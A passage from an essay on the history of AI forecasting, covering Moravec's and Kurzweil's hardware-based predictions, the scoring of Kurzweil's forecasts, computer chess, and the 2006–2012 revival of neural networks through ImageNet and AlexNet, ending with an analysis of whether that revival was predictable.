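| 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 100 billion MIPS | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |

A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power is only about ten doublings, which moves the predicted date by about 15 years if each doubling takes 18 months. This tolerance for error is the method's main attraction, because nobody knew the brain's computing power to within a factor of 1,000. The doubling time matters about as much, though it seems more certain. With Moravec's own brain estimate, changing the doubling time from one year to two moves the date by more than 17 years. He thought the doubling time might keep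 shrinking.

Moravec also had some freedom in choosing the inputs. His article gives the brain 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million. If he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, his brain estimate would have been 100 times lower and the date ten years earlier. The earlier forecasts he listed in 2004 show how much his inputs changed.

| Written | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Date |
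|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $10^{12}$ | A million linked chips, given an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | Not revised | A supercomputer, given the effort spent on weapons laboratories | About 20 years later |
| 1988 | $10^{13}$ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | $10^{14}$ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Between 1974 and 1988, Moravec's forecast date moved about four decades later. His early forecasts did not strictly fail, since they depended on vast projects that nobody funded. But in his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still thought that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". From 1988 to 1998 the date hardly moved, although he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the price he assumed for the computer to a tenth. If computing power per dollar doubled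 every 18 months, those two changes should have added about ten years. He explained that the cost of computing had started to fall faster.

Moravec's 1998 calculation forecast hardware well. By 2025 a gaming graphics card that cost about $2,000 could do roughly $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations a second. The machine he described thus arrived at about the time he expected, although these operations are not quite the same as the instructions he counted, and a graphics card is fast only at work that can be split into many parallel pieces.

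### Kurzweil and Vinge

Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a computer costing a few thousand dollars to match this by 2019.

He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, so he could give an early date despite his larger estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, calls this pattern the "law of accelerating returns". He argues that when one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, the pressure to replace it produces another, and he traces the trend through 110 years that included wars and depressions. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered his brain estimate slightly,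 to $10^{16}$, kept 2029 as the date when a machine would pass the Turing test, and gave 2045 for a "singularity" in which machine intelligence would far exceed that of all people combined.

The hardware Kurzweil predicted for 2019 did not arrive on time. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a hostile blog post, puts an Apple computer costing over $10,000 at 11 trillion operations a second. That is about 1/1,800 of the predicted speed, or nearly 11 doublings short. At 18 months per doubling, Kurzweil's date was about 16 years too early.

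The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who also reasoned largely from hardware, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. These dates agree fairly well, but the agreement is weak evidence because they come from the same kind of calculation applied to the same history of computers. The forecasters were not a varied group either. Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the 65 forecasts in his collection to a tight-knit circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them from the same mailing lists.

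### Hardware without a program

The obvious objection to the formula is that it gives a date for the hardware but not for the software. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured over $10^{13}$ operations a second, which equalled his 1988 estimate for the brain. In 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed his higher estimate, from 1998. Neither machine was intelligent, because nobody knew how to program it to be.

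Moravec replied that researchers would find the programs once they had cheap enough computers to experiment on. He pointed out that computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. On this view, the disappointing results of those thirty years showed only what programs could do with about as much computing power as an insect has.

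He had some evidence for this. Programs that read printed text became good in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, but people still had to specify the parts of letters by hand. At around 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec expected learning to matter more as programs acquired too many adjustable numbers for anyone to set. He also predicted that big computers would process large training sets and that manufacturers would then copy the results into many smaller machines. This is a good description of how companies now build and distribute AI systems, but he did not predict that neural networks with many layers would be the method that succeeded.

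The reply makes it plausible that hardware sets the pace, but it gives no way to calculate how long the programs will take. The formula in effect assumes that they will be ready as soon as the hardware is. A twenty-year delay would throw the forecast off by more than a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would. Moravec's figure is also only for the computing power needed to run an intelligent program. Training one may take far more, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate that amount in a later model.

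### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil made so many dated predictions that people have been able to grade them. He graded his own 147 predictions for 2009, from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He therefore claimed a success rate of 86%.

Independent graders gave much lower scores. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), nine volunteers judged 172 statements from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. The corresponding figures from a separate group of volunteers were 30% and 57%. Armstrong thought Kurzweil had "very poor self-assessment" but still considered him an acceptable forecaster, because many of the statements were quite specific and random guessing would have done worse.

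| Predictions for | Graded by | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% (a further 12% partially correct) |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | A separate group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Much of the gap comes from how generously one reads his predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as true because people clipped music players to their sleeves. He also counted a prediction as essentially correct if he thought it would come true within a few years, arguing that he had written about decades rather than exact years. That is a reasonable way to judge whether he foresaw a technology, but it makes his dates too loose to mean much.

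The last row comes from a later exercise on 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers classed 52% as plainly false and another 15% as weakly false. The worst failures concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller would seem to be in the room. One reader, commenting on Armstrong's results around 2020, thought that Kurzweil had predicted software better than hardware, even though he based his dates on hardware. The reader's examples included speech recognition and translation apps, but several of those predictions had come true only in the previous few years.

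None of these scores measures calibration, because Kurzweil gave no probabilities. They also depend on how many easy predictions a book contains. For example, the prediction for 2019 that volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist. The results suggest that his predicted dates were generally too early. This is only weak evidence that his date for human-level AI is also too early, because most of the graded predictions were about gadgets and social trends. He has bet money on the 2029 date against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

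### Chess, where extrapolation worked

Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion was a guess from very early programs. McCarthy made a similar mistake. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess player, bet McCarthy and others that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and Levy won the bet. Before it was settled, McCarthy wrote in his reply to Lighthill that he would lose £250 if programs were still no better than experienced amateurs by 1978, and that this would not greatly surprise him.

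By then there was a trend in computer chess to extrapolate. In 1958 the first full chess program "played atrociously", in Moravec's words, and by 1972 Lighthill could compare the best programs to county club players. Programs improved mainly by looking further ahead. Because of the combinatorial explosion, each extra half-move (a move by one side) multiplies the sequences to search by about 35, but a program can skip lines that cannot affect its choice, which in favourable cases cuts the multiplier to about six. Six is roughly 2.6 doublings, so programs would keep gaining half-moves as long as computers kept doubling in speed. Moravec estimated that the number of sequences a machine could explore grew ten-million-fold in forty years, which is a doubling about every 21 months, or one more half-move every four and a half years.

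In a book written in the mid-1980s, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. The forecast was a success, since Kurzweil had named a specific event and a deadline more than ten years in advance.

The forecast, which simply extended the trend, also did better than a leading researcher's theory of what a chess program would need. McCarthy had written that master-level chess would require more than better searching, and that programs would have to recognise patterns and reason about "chess ideas". Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves. Its builders added a library of openings and endings and tuned its scoring with the help of grandmasters, but they credited its play above all to speed.

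Chess suited this kind of forecast unusually well. Players have numerical ratings, so everyone could see how far the programs had to go, and one method kept playing better as computers got faster. Computer companies wanted the publicity and lent chess programmers their best machines, while most AI researchers worked on computers that ran at 1 MIPS. Nobody had a comparable curve of progress for conversation or common sense.

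Moravec nevertheless used Deep Blue to support his estimate for the whole brain. He calculated that Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer when playing chess, about one-thirtieth of his figure for a person. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction, and one part in 30,000, which would have sounded no less plausible, would have supported a brain estimate 1,000 times higher.

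Deep Blue mastered chess without doing most of what people do when they play, so it did not reveal the core of intelligence that early researchers had hoped to find in the game. A person who could see only a few moves ahead would need judgement and memory for patterns to compete with Kasparov, and might use those abilities on other tasks. Deep Blue searched through possible moves instead, and its special chips could only process chess moves. On any other task it was a 1,000-MIPS computer, which Moravec reckoned was equal to a single human retina.

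## 2006–2012: how neural networks came back and who expected it

The learning programs that Moravec expected turned out to be neural networks, which most specialists had abandoned by 2000. Their revival lasted from 2006 to 2012, and for most of that time few people outside a small group of supporters paid attention.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The first layer receives raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The last layer produces the answer, such as a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that training starts with random weights. The network then works through many examples,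 and after each one the training program adjusts the weights to strengthen connections that push towards the right answer and weaken those that push away from it.

The difficulty is working out how to change a weight in an early layer, because it affects the answer only through all the later ones. Backpropagation does this with the chain rule from calculus. Take a network with one input $x$, one hidden neuron $h = w_1 x$ and an output $y = w_2 h$. If the right answer is $t$ and the error is $E = (y-t)^2$, then

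$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = 2(y-t)\,h \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = 2(y-t)\,w_2\,x$$

Both expressions contain $2(y-t)$, so the program calculates it once at the output and passes it backwards. Suppose $x = 1$, $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 2$ and the correct output is 2. The network outputs 1, so the error is 1. The slopes are $-1$ for $w_2$ and $-4$ for $w_1$, so raising either weight would reduce the error. Subtracting a tenth of each slope from its weight gives $w_1 = 0.9$ and $w_2 = 2.1$. The output is now 1.89, and the error falls to about 0.01. Real networks do the same with thousands or millions of weights, in smaller steps.

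David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986, although others had found the basic idea earlier. Hinton moved to the University of Toronto the following year and became the best-known advocate of neural networks.

### Check readers and the move to support vector machines

Yann LeCun worked with Hinton for a year before joining Bell Labs in 1988, where he used backpropagation to train convolutional networks. Each neuron in such a network receives input from only a small patch of the image, and neurons covering different patches share the same weights, so the network detects the same feature everywhere. *Learning Hierarchies of Invariant Visual Features* (LeCun, 2009), a set of slides for a talk, shows a network that passes 5-by-5 filters over a 32-by-32 image. Each filter uses 25 weights to produce a 28-by-28 map. Connecting every pixel separately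 to every point on the map would take more than 800,000 weights.

These networks worked well enough to sell. LeCun says the first check readers went into service in 1996. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as quoted by Understanding AI, says that at one point they read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States.

But researchers struggled to get similar results with larger and more complicated images, and networks with many layers were hard to train. Part of the problem was the function inside each neuron, which was often an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies by one of these slopes for every layer, so after five layers the correction can shrink to less than a thousandth of its original size.

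Many researchers therefore moved to support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes of examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The mathematics is elegant, and training always finds the best boundary for the data, whereas backpropagation can settle on a mediocre set of weights. To classify images, however, an SVM needs a good description of each one. Vision researchers designed these descriptions by hand, choosing, for example, to record the directions of edges around many points.

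Vision researchers had good evidence for preferring hand-designed features. On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, programs had only 30 training images per category. An SVM with hand-designed features recognised 66.2% of the test images correctly, and a convolutional network recognised 26.0%. LeCun wrote "OUCH!" next to the figures on his slide. The convolutional network did better than the SVM when there were plenty of labelled examples. On a large set of photographs of toys, it got 7.8% wrong, compared with 43.3% for the SVM. But those photographs showed just 50 toys in five categories, so a vision researcher could reasonably doubt that the result would carry over to ordinary scenes.

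### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues published a way to train deep networks that needed few labels. The first layer learns to turn each image into a code from which a program can approximately rebuild the image. Each later layer does the same with the codes from the layer before it. Researchers train the network on labelled examples only after these steps. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal and LeCun's in New York published related methods within a year or so.

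The supporters took this as evidence that deep networks could be trained after all, but few others were convinced. Hinton told VentureBeat in 2022 that as recently as 2007 "it wasn't appropriate to have two papers on deep learning at a conference". A student who took Princeton's AI course in autumn 2008, and later wrote the Understanding AI article, got the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. The new methods did well on handwritten digits, which vision researchers regarded as a toy problem, but helped little with the photographs those researchers cared about.

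LeCun's own figures from 2009 suggest that a very simple change, ignoring the sign of each neuron's output, mattered more than the training method. With filters learned from unlabelled images, his system recognised 16% of Caltech-101 images without this change and 51% with it. Learned filters also did no better than a standard set designed by hand.

### Graphics chips, speech and traffic signs

A graphics processing unit (GPU), which chip makers developed for video games, performs many calculations at once, while a computer's main processor performs them largely in sequence. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had scientific tasks in mind, such as simulating weather and searching for oil. Investors disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price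 had fallen by 70%, though the financial crisis presumably explains some of that. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

GPUs suit neural networks because the neurons in a layer can all calculate their sums at the same time. NVIDIA's *Accelerating AI with GPUs* claims that the company's chips made training 10 to 20 times as fast, while Understanding AI puts the gain for the 2012 network at hundreds of times. Even the lower estimate would cut a three-month experiment to about a week.

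Speech researchers saw the benefit first. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech recogniser, and he was surprised by how good the results were. He later recalled telling a thousand machine-learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then asking the company for a free one, which it refused to give him. LeCun (2013) dates the arrival of deep networks in speech recognition to 2010, two years before they took over object recognition.

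Meanwhile, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland were setting records in image recognition. Their 2010 network for handwritten digits had about 12 million weights and no convolutional layers. They trained it on a GPU with ordinary backpropagation and distorted copies of the training images. *databases for AI*, a list of published results, gives its error rate as 0.35%, against 0.39% for a 2006 convolutional network that was first trained on unlabelled images. A big enough network apparently did not need the layer-by-layer method.

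In 2011 the same laboratory won a contest to recognise traffic signs with an error rate of about 0.6%, roughly half the human rate. In the summer of 2012 it presented improved results on several image collections at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main meetings. Vision researchers could have known about GPU-trained convolutional networks months before the result that convinced them. But digits and traffic signs are small, tidy images in few categories, so these successes did not show that the networks could handle ordinary photographs.

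### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, who became a professor at Princeton in January 2007, was working on image data. She had built Caltech-101 and found that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied image collections. She was struck by an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, and planned a collection covering everything people commonly see.

Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that hired undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where many people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years. The first published version of ImageNet, in 2009, had over 3 million images, and the dataset eventually held about 14 million in nearly 22,000 categories, with three people checking each image. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), earlier collections such as LabelMe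 and PASCAL VOC had between 9,000 and 37,000 images.

Li's colleagues were doubtful. In her memoir she recalls a mentor telling her in 2007, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." CVPR accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009 only as a poster. The team handed out ImageNet-branded pens to attract interest, according to the journalist Dave Gershgorn, quoted in Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet*. People were sceptical that more data would lead to better programs. That was a reasonable view in 2009, when the best methods relied on features designed by researchers rather than learned from data.

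To get people to use the collection, Li turned part of it into an annual contest with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses about each test image, and its error rate was the share of images for which none was right. In their slides for the first contest, in 2010, Li and Deng told entrants that success would provide techniques for indexing and searching images, but they did not promise a change in AI as a whole.

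Eleven teams entered in 2010 and four in 2011. Both winners used hand-designed features and SVMs. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody submitted a deep learning model in either year, so even supporters of neural networks had not yet used the contest to make their case. Li recalls that after the second contest, she began to wonder whether she had lost her bet.

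### What people expected before October 2012

Much of what people now quote about this period comes from memoirs and interviews that date from after the outcome was known. A few records from the time survive, and in them supporters of neural networks were right about the general direction but less clear about what would work next.

LeCun's talk of March 2009 is the most specific. He called learning features, instead of designing them, "the next frontier", and said that convolutional networks worked very well when they had many labelled examples. He also repeated an argument from his 2007 paper with Bengio about why networks need many layers. A circuit that computes whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are switched on needs 19 simple components if it can combine inputs two at a time in successive layers, but about half a million if it has only two layers. LeCun and Bengio expected the same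 to be true of vision, where edges combine into parts and parts into objects.

But most of the talk was about learning from unlabelled images, because LeCun thought labelled ones were too scarce. Li published ImageNet a few months later. LeCun had correctly described the conditions under which his networks would win, but he was trying to work around them and didn't expect anyone to meet them.

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio sat on a panel with several other researchers at a deep learning workshop in December 2010. *NIPS 2010* (2010), an attendee's blog post, reports general agreement that deep learning had concentrated too much on classification, which assigns one label to a whole image. Most vision researchers were by then working on harder tasks, such as outlining each object. LeCun said that progress on images would require more structured models. Less than two years later, the breakthrough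 came in classification, from a larger version of the kind of network LeCun had built in the 1990s.

Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher at Berkeley, argued at the same workshop that programs would need much more detailed labels, along with clues from depth and movement, to learn what objects are like. He compared learning to recognise objects from boxes drawn around them to "learning language from a list of sentences". The 2012 network was trained with even less detailed labels, just one per image and no boxes.

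Schmidhuber's group published results rather than predictions. Hinton's work shows that he thought neural networks were worth pursuing, but his statements that he knew they would win come from later interviews. The statements from 2009 and 2010 gave no year by which neural networks would overtake the alternatives.

### AlexNet

Hinton entered the 2012 contest with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their network, now known as AlexNet, won by more than ten percentage points. The figures below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest.

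| Year | Winner | Method | Winner's error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and two universities | Hand-designed features and an SVM | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features and SVMs | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Deep convolutional network | 15.3% | 26.2% |

The team got the 15.3% figure by averaging the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. Using only the contest's own images, the team scored 16.4%, and a single network scored 18.2%, still eight points better than the runner-up.

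The runner-up in 2012 did slightly worse than the winner in 2011, but the 2012 images were probably harder, so this doesn't show that the older methods had stopped improving. The Xerox group, now working with the French institute INRIA, told ImageNet that its new way of training improved results by about 2% on practice images, yet its contest error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%. The 2010 test images allow a fairer comparison. On those, the best published error rate had fallen from 28.2% to 25.7% before AlexNet cut it to 17.0%.

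Most of AlexNet's design was about twenty years old. It was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, and it had eight layers, one more than LeCun's 1998 document reader. The biggest difference was size, since AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights and LeCun's network had 60,000. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe several newer techniques that made such a large network practical.

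They considered the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most important of these. It is a neuron that outputs $\max(0, x)$, passing positive totals through unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. Its slope for positive totals is always 1, so corrections do not shrink as they pass through it. In a test, a smaller network reached a given accuracy on the training images six times as fast with ReLUs as with a standard S-shaped function. The team said it could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs. Hinton and another student had published on them in 2010.

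A network with 60 million weights can memorise its training images and then fail on new ones. Hinton's group had recently developed a remedy called dropout, which switches off each neuron in certain layers with probability one half each time the network processes a training image. Because a neuron cannot rely on particular others being present, it has to learn something useful in combination with many different neurons. The team also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of each image.

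The network was too big for the memory of one graphics card, so Krizhevsky split it across two Nvidia GTX 580s, cards made for gamers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. The two-card network's error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a smaller network on one card. The team left out the layer-by-layer training that had revived interest in 2006 to keep the experiments simple, although they expected it to help.

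Only one of the three main ingredients, the network, came from people trying to make neural networks work. Huang had built CUDA for scientific computing in general, and Li had built ImageNet to improve vision programs of any kind. Krizhevsky and colleagues called Li's labelled images "the essential missing ingredient" in an epilogue to a 2017 reprint of their paper.

### Florence and the conversion of the field

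Krizhevsky presented the result at a workshop in Florence, which KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash* dates to 12 October 2012. Li had planned to stay home with her baby, but flew in from California when she saw the score. She recalls that she first reacted with disbelief, because most people in her field saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". According to Metz, LeCun stood up after the talk and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", adding, "This is proof."

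Others in the audience were impressed but asked whether other groups could reproduce the result, and whether the approach would also work for finding objects within an image. Most of them had their answer within a year, when the 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the first three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The winning error rate fell to 11.7%. Doubts about finding objects lasted a little longer, because the 2013 winner of that task still relied mainly on hand-designed features and used a convolutional network only to adjust its scores.

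The result caused enthusiasm, but people disagreed about what it meant. Within months, Google paid $44 million for a company that Hinton and his two students had formed. But in November 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that Hinton had built a better ladder, and that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He was questioning whether the networks would lead to human-level AI, not whether they could recognise images.

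### What they remembered afterwards

The participants' later accounts make the revival sound more certain than the earlier records do. In 2022 Hinton told VentureBeat that he had always known it was coming, and that "a bunch of us were convinced this had to be the future". LeCun said he had had "very little doubt that eventually" people would adopt techniques like his. Both kept working on neural networks when this was unfashionable, which supports their accounts. But LeCun mentioned no date, and in the same interview Hinton described the following decade's successes as "beyond my wildest dreams". He said he had expected neural networks to take many more years to transform machine translation.

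Li also said in 2022 that she had been confident in her hypothesis. Her memoir describes more doubt, but both accounts can be true if her confidence was in large datasets. Her reaction to the 2012 score shows that she did not have the same confidence in neural networks.

We know the doubters' reasons mostly from the people they doubted. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, at about the time of their own success, a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers may have put it differently. The field was also not completely closed to neural networks, since Cireşan's appeared at CVPR that same summer. Malik has described his own scepticism, and remembers telling Hinton that vision researchers would need to see results on the real-world image collections they used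 themselves. ImageNet was such a collection, and most of the field changed its methods within two years of AlexNet's success on it.

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, LeCun said he was surprised by how late the revolution came and how fast it moved once it started, because he had expected a more gradual change.

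## Could the revival of deep learning have been predicted?

In the summer of 2012, a careful observer had good reason to expect machines to get better at recognising images, and a reasonable case for betting on neural networks. She had much less basis for predicting the year of the breakthrough, and very little for predicting what deep learning went on to do. It is hard to judge this now using only what people could have known before Krizhevsky spoke in Florence that October.

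### The capability

Vision researchers assumed that programs would eventually sort ordinary photographs into categories, but they were surprised by how much the scores improved in a single year. Even that jump was smaller than its reputation suggests. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* extends the trend from the 2010 and 2011 contests and calculates how many years ahead of it AlexNet was. The results can be reproduced from the best error rates, which were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet when it used only the contest's own images.

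| Measure of progress | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | Gain from 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Number of times the error rate halved | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Rise in 1 ÷ error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

In the first row, 9.4 points is about four times 2.4, so AlexNet made four years of progress in one and was three years early. A researcher who extended the same three trends at the end of 2011 would have expected AlexNet's score to be reached between 2015 and 2018.

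The calculation rests on two contests, too few to establish a trend, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". Li was more pessimistic about the same results and began to doubt her bet. According to her memoir, quoted by Understanding AI, she considered even the 2010 winner only a slight improvement on work elsewhere.

No team had entered a deep network in either contest. These flat scores are therefore weaker evidence than they look that nobody could have predicted the breakthrough, though people often cite them to show this. They do show that hand-designed features were improving slowly, which is a reason to look for another method.

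### The method

The case for betting on neural networks was already fairly good by 2010. Hinton's group had surprising results in speech recognition, and Cireşan and his colleagues held the record for handwritten digits. LeCun's slides of March 2009 contained more specific evidence. His convolutional network did much worse than hand-designed features on Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category, but much better than them on a far larger set of photographs of toys. The ImageNet contest supplied about 1,200 images per category, forty times as many as Caltech-101. Anyone who thought that the number of labelled images explained LeCun's two results could have bet on a convolutional network as soon as Li announced the contest.

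The strongest argument that the method was predictable is that every part of it was public two years before AlexNet. But nobody acted on it in 2010 or 2011, including LeCun, who was more interested in learning without labels.

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks why he and almost everyone else ignored neural networks. He credits Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hans Moravec and a few others with foreseeing what happened, though Moravec expected learning programs and cheap hardware and did not single out neural networks. Gwern says he is usually willing to believe a graph of a trend, but he can't remember one that showed neural networks improving.

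Gwern argues that the field was in an "epistemic trap". When computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program, as vision researchers did when they chose which edges to record. A general method that has to learn everything from examples does worse under those conditions, even if it would win with a thousand times the resources. Nobody can afford the experiment that would show this, so students and money go to the hand-built programs. As computers get cheaper, a few enthusiasts can eventually test many designs on a single graphics card, and the neglected method starts breaking records. Gwern calls the computing power that had built up unused a "hardware overhang", and thinks it made the advance look sudden.

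He also argues that the delay was unavoidable. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive demonstrations on supercomputers years earlier. But finding those techniques took many failed attempts, and nobody would have paid for that many on a supercomputer. He doubts that inventing backpropagation in the 1950s, or convolutional networks in the 1970s, would have changed much.

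The trap describes the Caltech-101 result well but fits 2009 to 2012 less well, because by then LeCun had compared the two methods on a larger dataset and the network had performed better. Gwern's theory also applies equally to ideas that were neglected for good reason. A researcher working on formal logic in 1995 could also have said that his programs needed only bigger computers, and nobody could have afforded the computers to prove him wrong.

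The same problem affects the common lesson that people should have listened to Hinton. Understanding AI concludes from AlexNet that it is a mistake to become too attached to conventional wisdom, and that the field may again need "stubborn nonconformists". But AI has had many stubborn nonconformists. McCarthy was as eminent as Hinton and pursued logic for decades with as much conviction. Suppose ten unfashionable approaches each had a devoted following in 2005, and one of them was going to succeed. A funder who judged by conviction alone would have had a one-in-ten chance of picking it. By 2011, the better reason to back neural networks was their run of recent records, which people could know about without ever having met Hinton.

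### The date

For someone who had already chosen neural networks, the obvious way to estimate a date was to use the falling cost of computing, as Moravec did for the whole brain. LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 adjustable weights, or parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{60{,}000{,}000}{60{,}000}\right) \approx 10$$

If the affordable size of a network had doubled every 18 months from 1998, it would have reached AlexNet's size in 2013, or in 2018 if it had doubled every 24 months. The earlier date is only a year after AlexNet appeared, which makes the breakthrough look predictable.

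This calculation is a reconstruction, and nobody is known to have published it before 2012. It also assumes that 60 million parameters were enough, which nobody knew in 1998 because only AlexNet's success showed it. A forecaster whose guess was off by a factor of ten would have got quite different dates.

| Parameters assumed necessary | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
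| 6 million | 2008 | 2011 |
| 60 million (AlexNet) | 2013 | 2018 |
| 600 million | 2018 | 2025 |

The calculation also leaves out training data. The computing needed to train a network is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. LeCun's 1998 network learned from 60,000 handwritten digits, while AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs, twenty times as many. Including that factor adds 4.3 doublings and moves the forecast to between 2019 and 2027.

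Graphics chips then broke the trend in the other direction. NVIDIA estimates that they made training 10 to 20 times as fast, which is equivalent to 3.3 to 4.3 doublings, or roughly five to nine years of progress. The simple calculation therefore comes out close to 2012 partly by luck, because it omits two large factors that roughly cancel. A forecaster in 1998 had no particular reason to expect the speedup from graphics chips, but by late 2009 she did, because Hinton had just told a thousand researchers to buy them.

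Forecasters also can't predict from the cost of computing when a million labelled photographs will exist. Understanding AI points out that LeCun would have lacked the images to train a large network in the early 1990s even with a big enough supercomputer. Li relied on Google's image search and Amazon Mechanical Turk, neither of which existed then.

The revival needed a workable deep network, cheap parallel chips and a huge labelled dataset. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2012, the chance of having all three was one in eight. These probabilities are invented, but they show why it would have been unreasonable to predict a date confidently in 1998. By the end of 2009 all three were public, and the remaining uncertainty was how soon someone would combine them. One reader of the Understanding AI article argued that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the separate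 components did not work until someone put them together. That was a fair defence in 2005 but a poor one after 2009, when networks trained on graphics chips were already working for speech recognition.

Claude Shannon predicted in 1963 that neural networks would produce few spectacular results within a decade or two. He was right, but he gave only an earliest date for such results. LeCun and the other supporters who spoke in 2009 and 2010 named the method but gave no year, and Gwern quotes no dated forecast about neural networks from Schmidhuber or Moravec.

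### The consequences

By 2011, similar networks trained in much the same way had done well at recognizing speech, digits and traffic signs. This gave researchers some reason to expect success at other kinds of perception with enough data, but little reason to expect that the networks would translate languages or hold a conversation. The curves that later made progress in language models partly predictable did not yet exist.

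Gwern watched deep learning closely after AlexNet and noticed two unusual things: it was strongest at the tasks that had always given AI the most trouble, and it kept improving as the networks grew. Even so, he became convinced only "gradually" that the approach had a real chance of leading to human-level AI, after years of reading papers and after a program had beaten a Go champion. His experience suggests that a forecaster in 2011, before AlexNet, could hardly have done better.

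### Predicting an invention without making it

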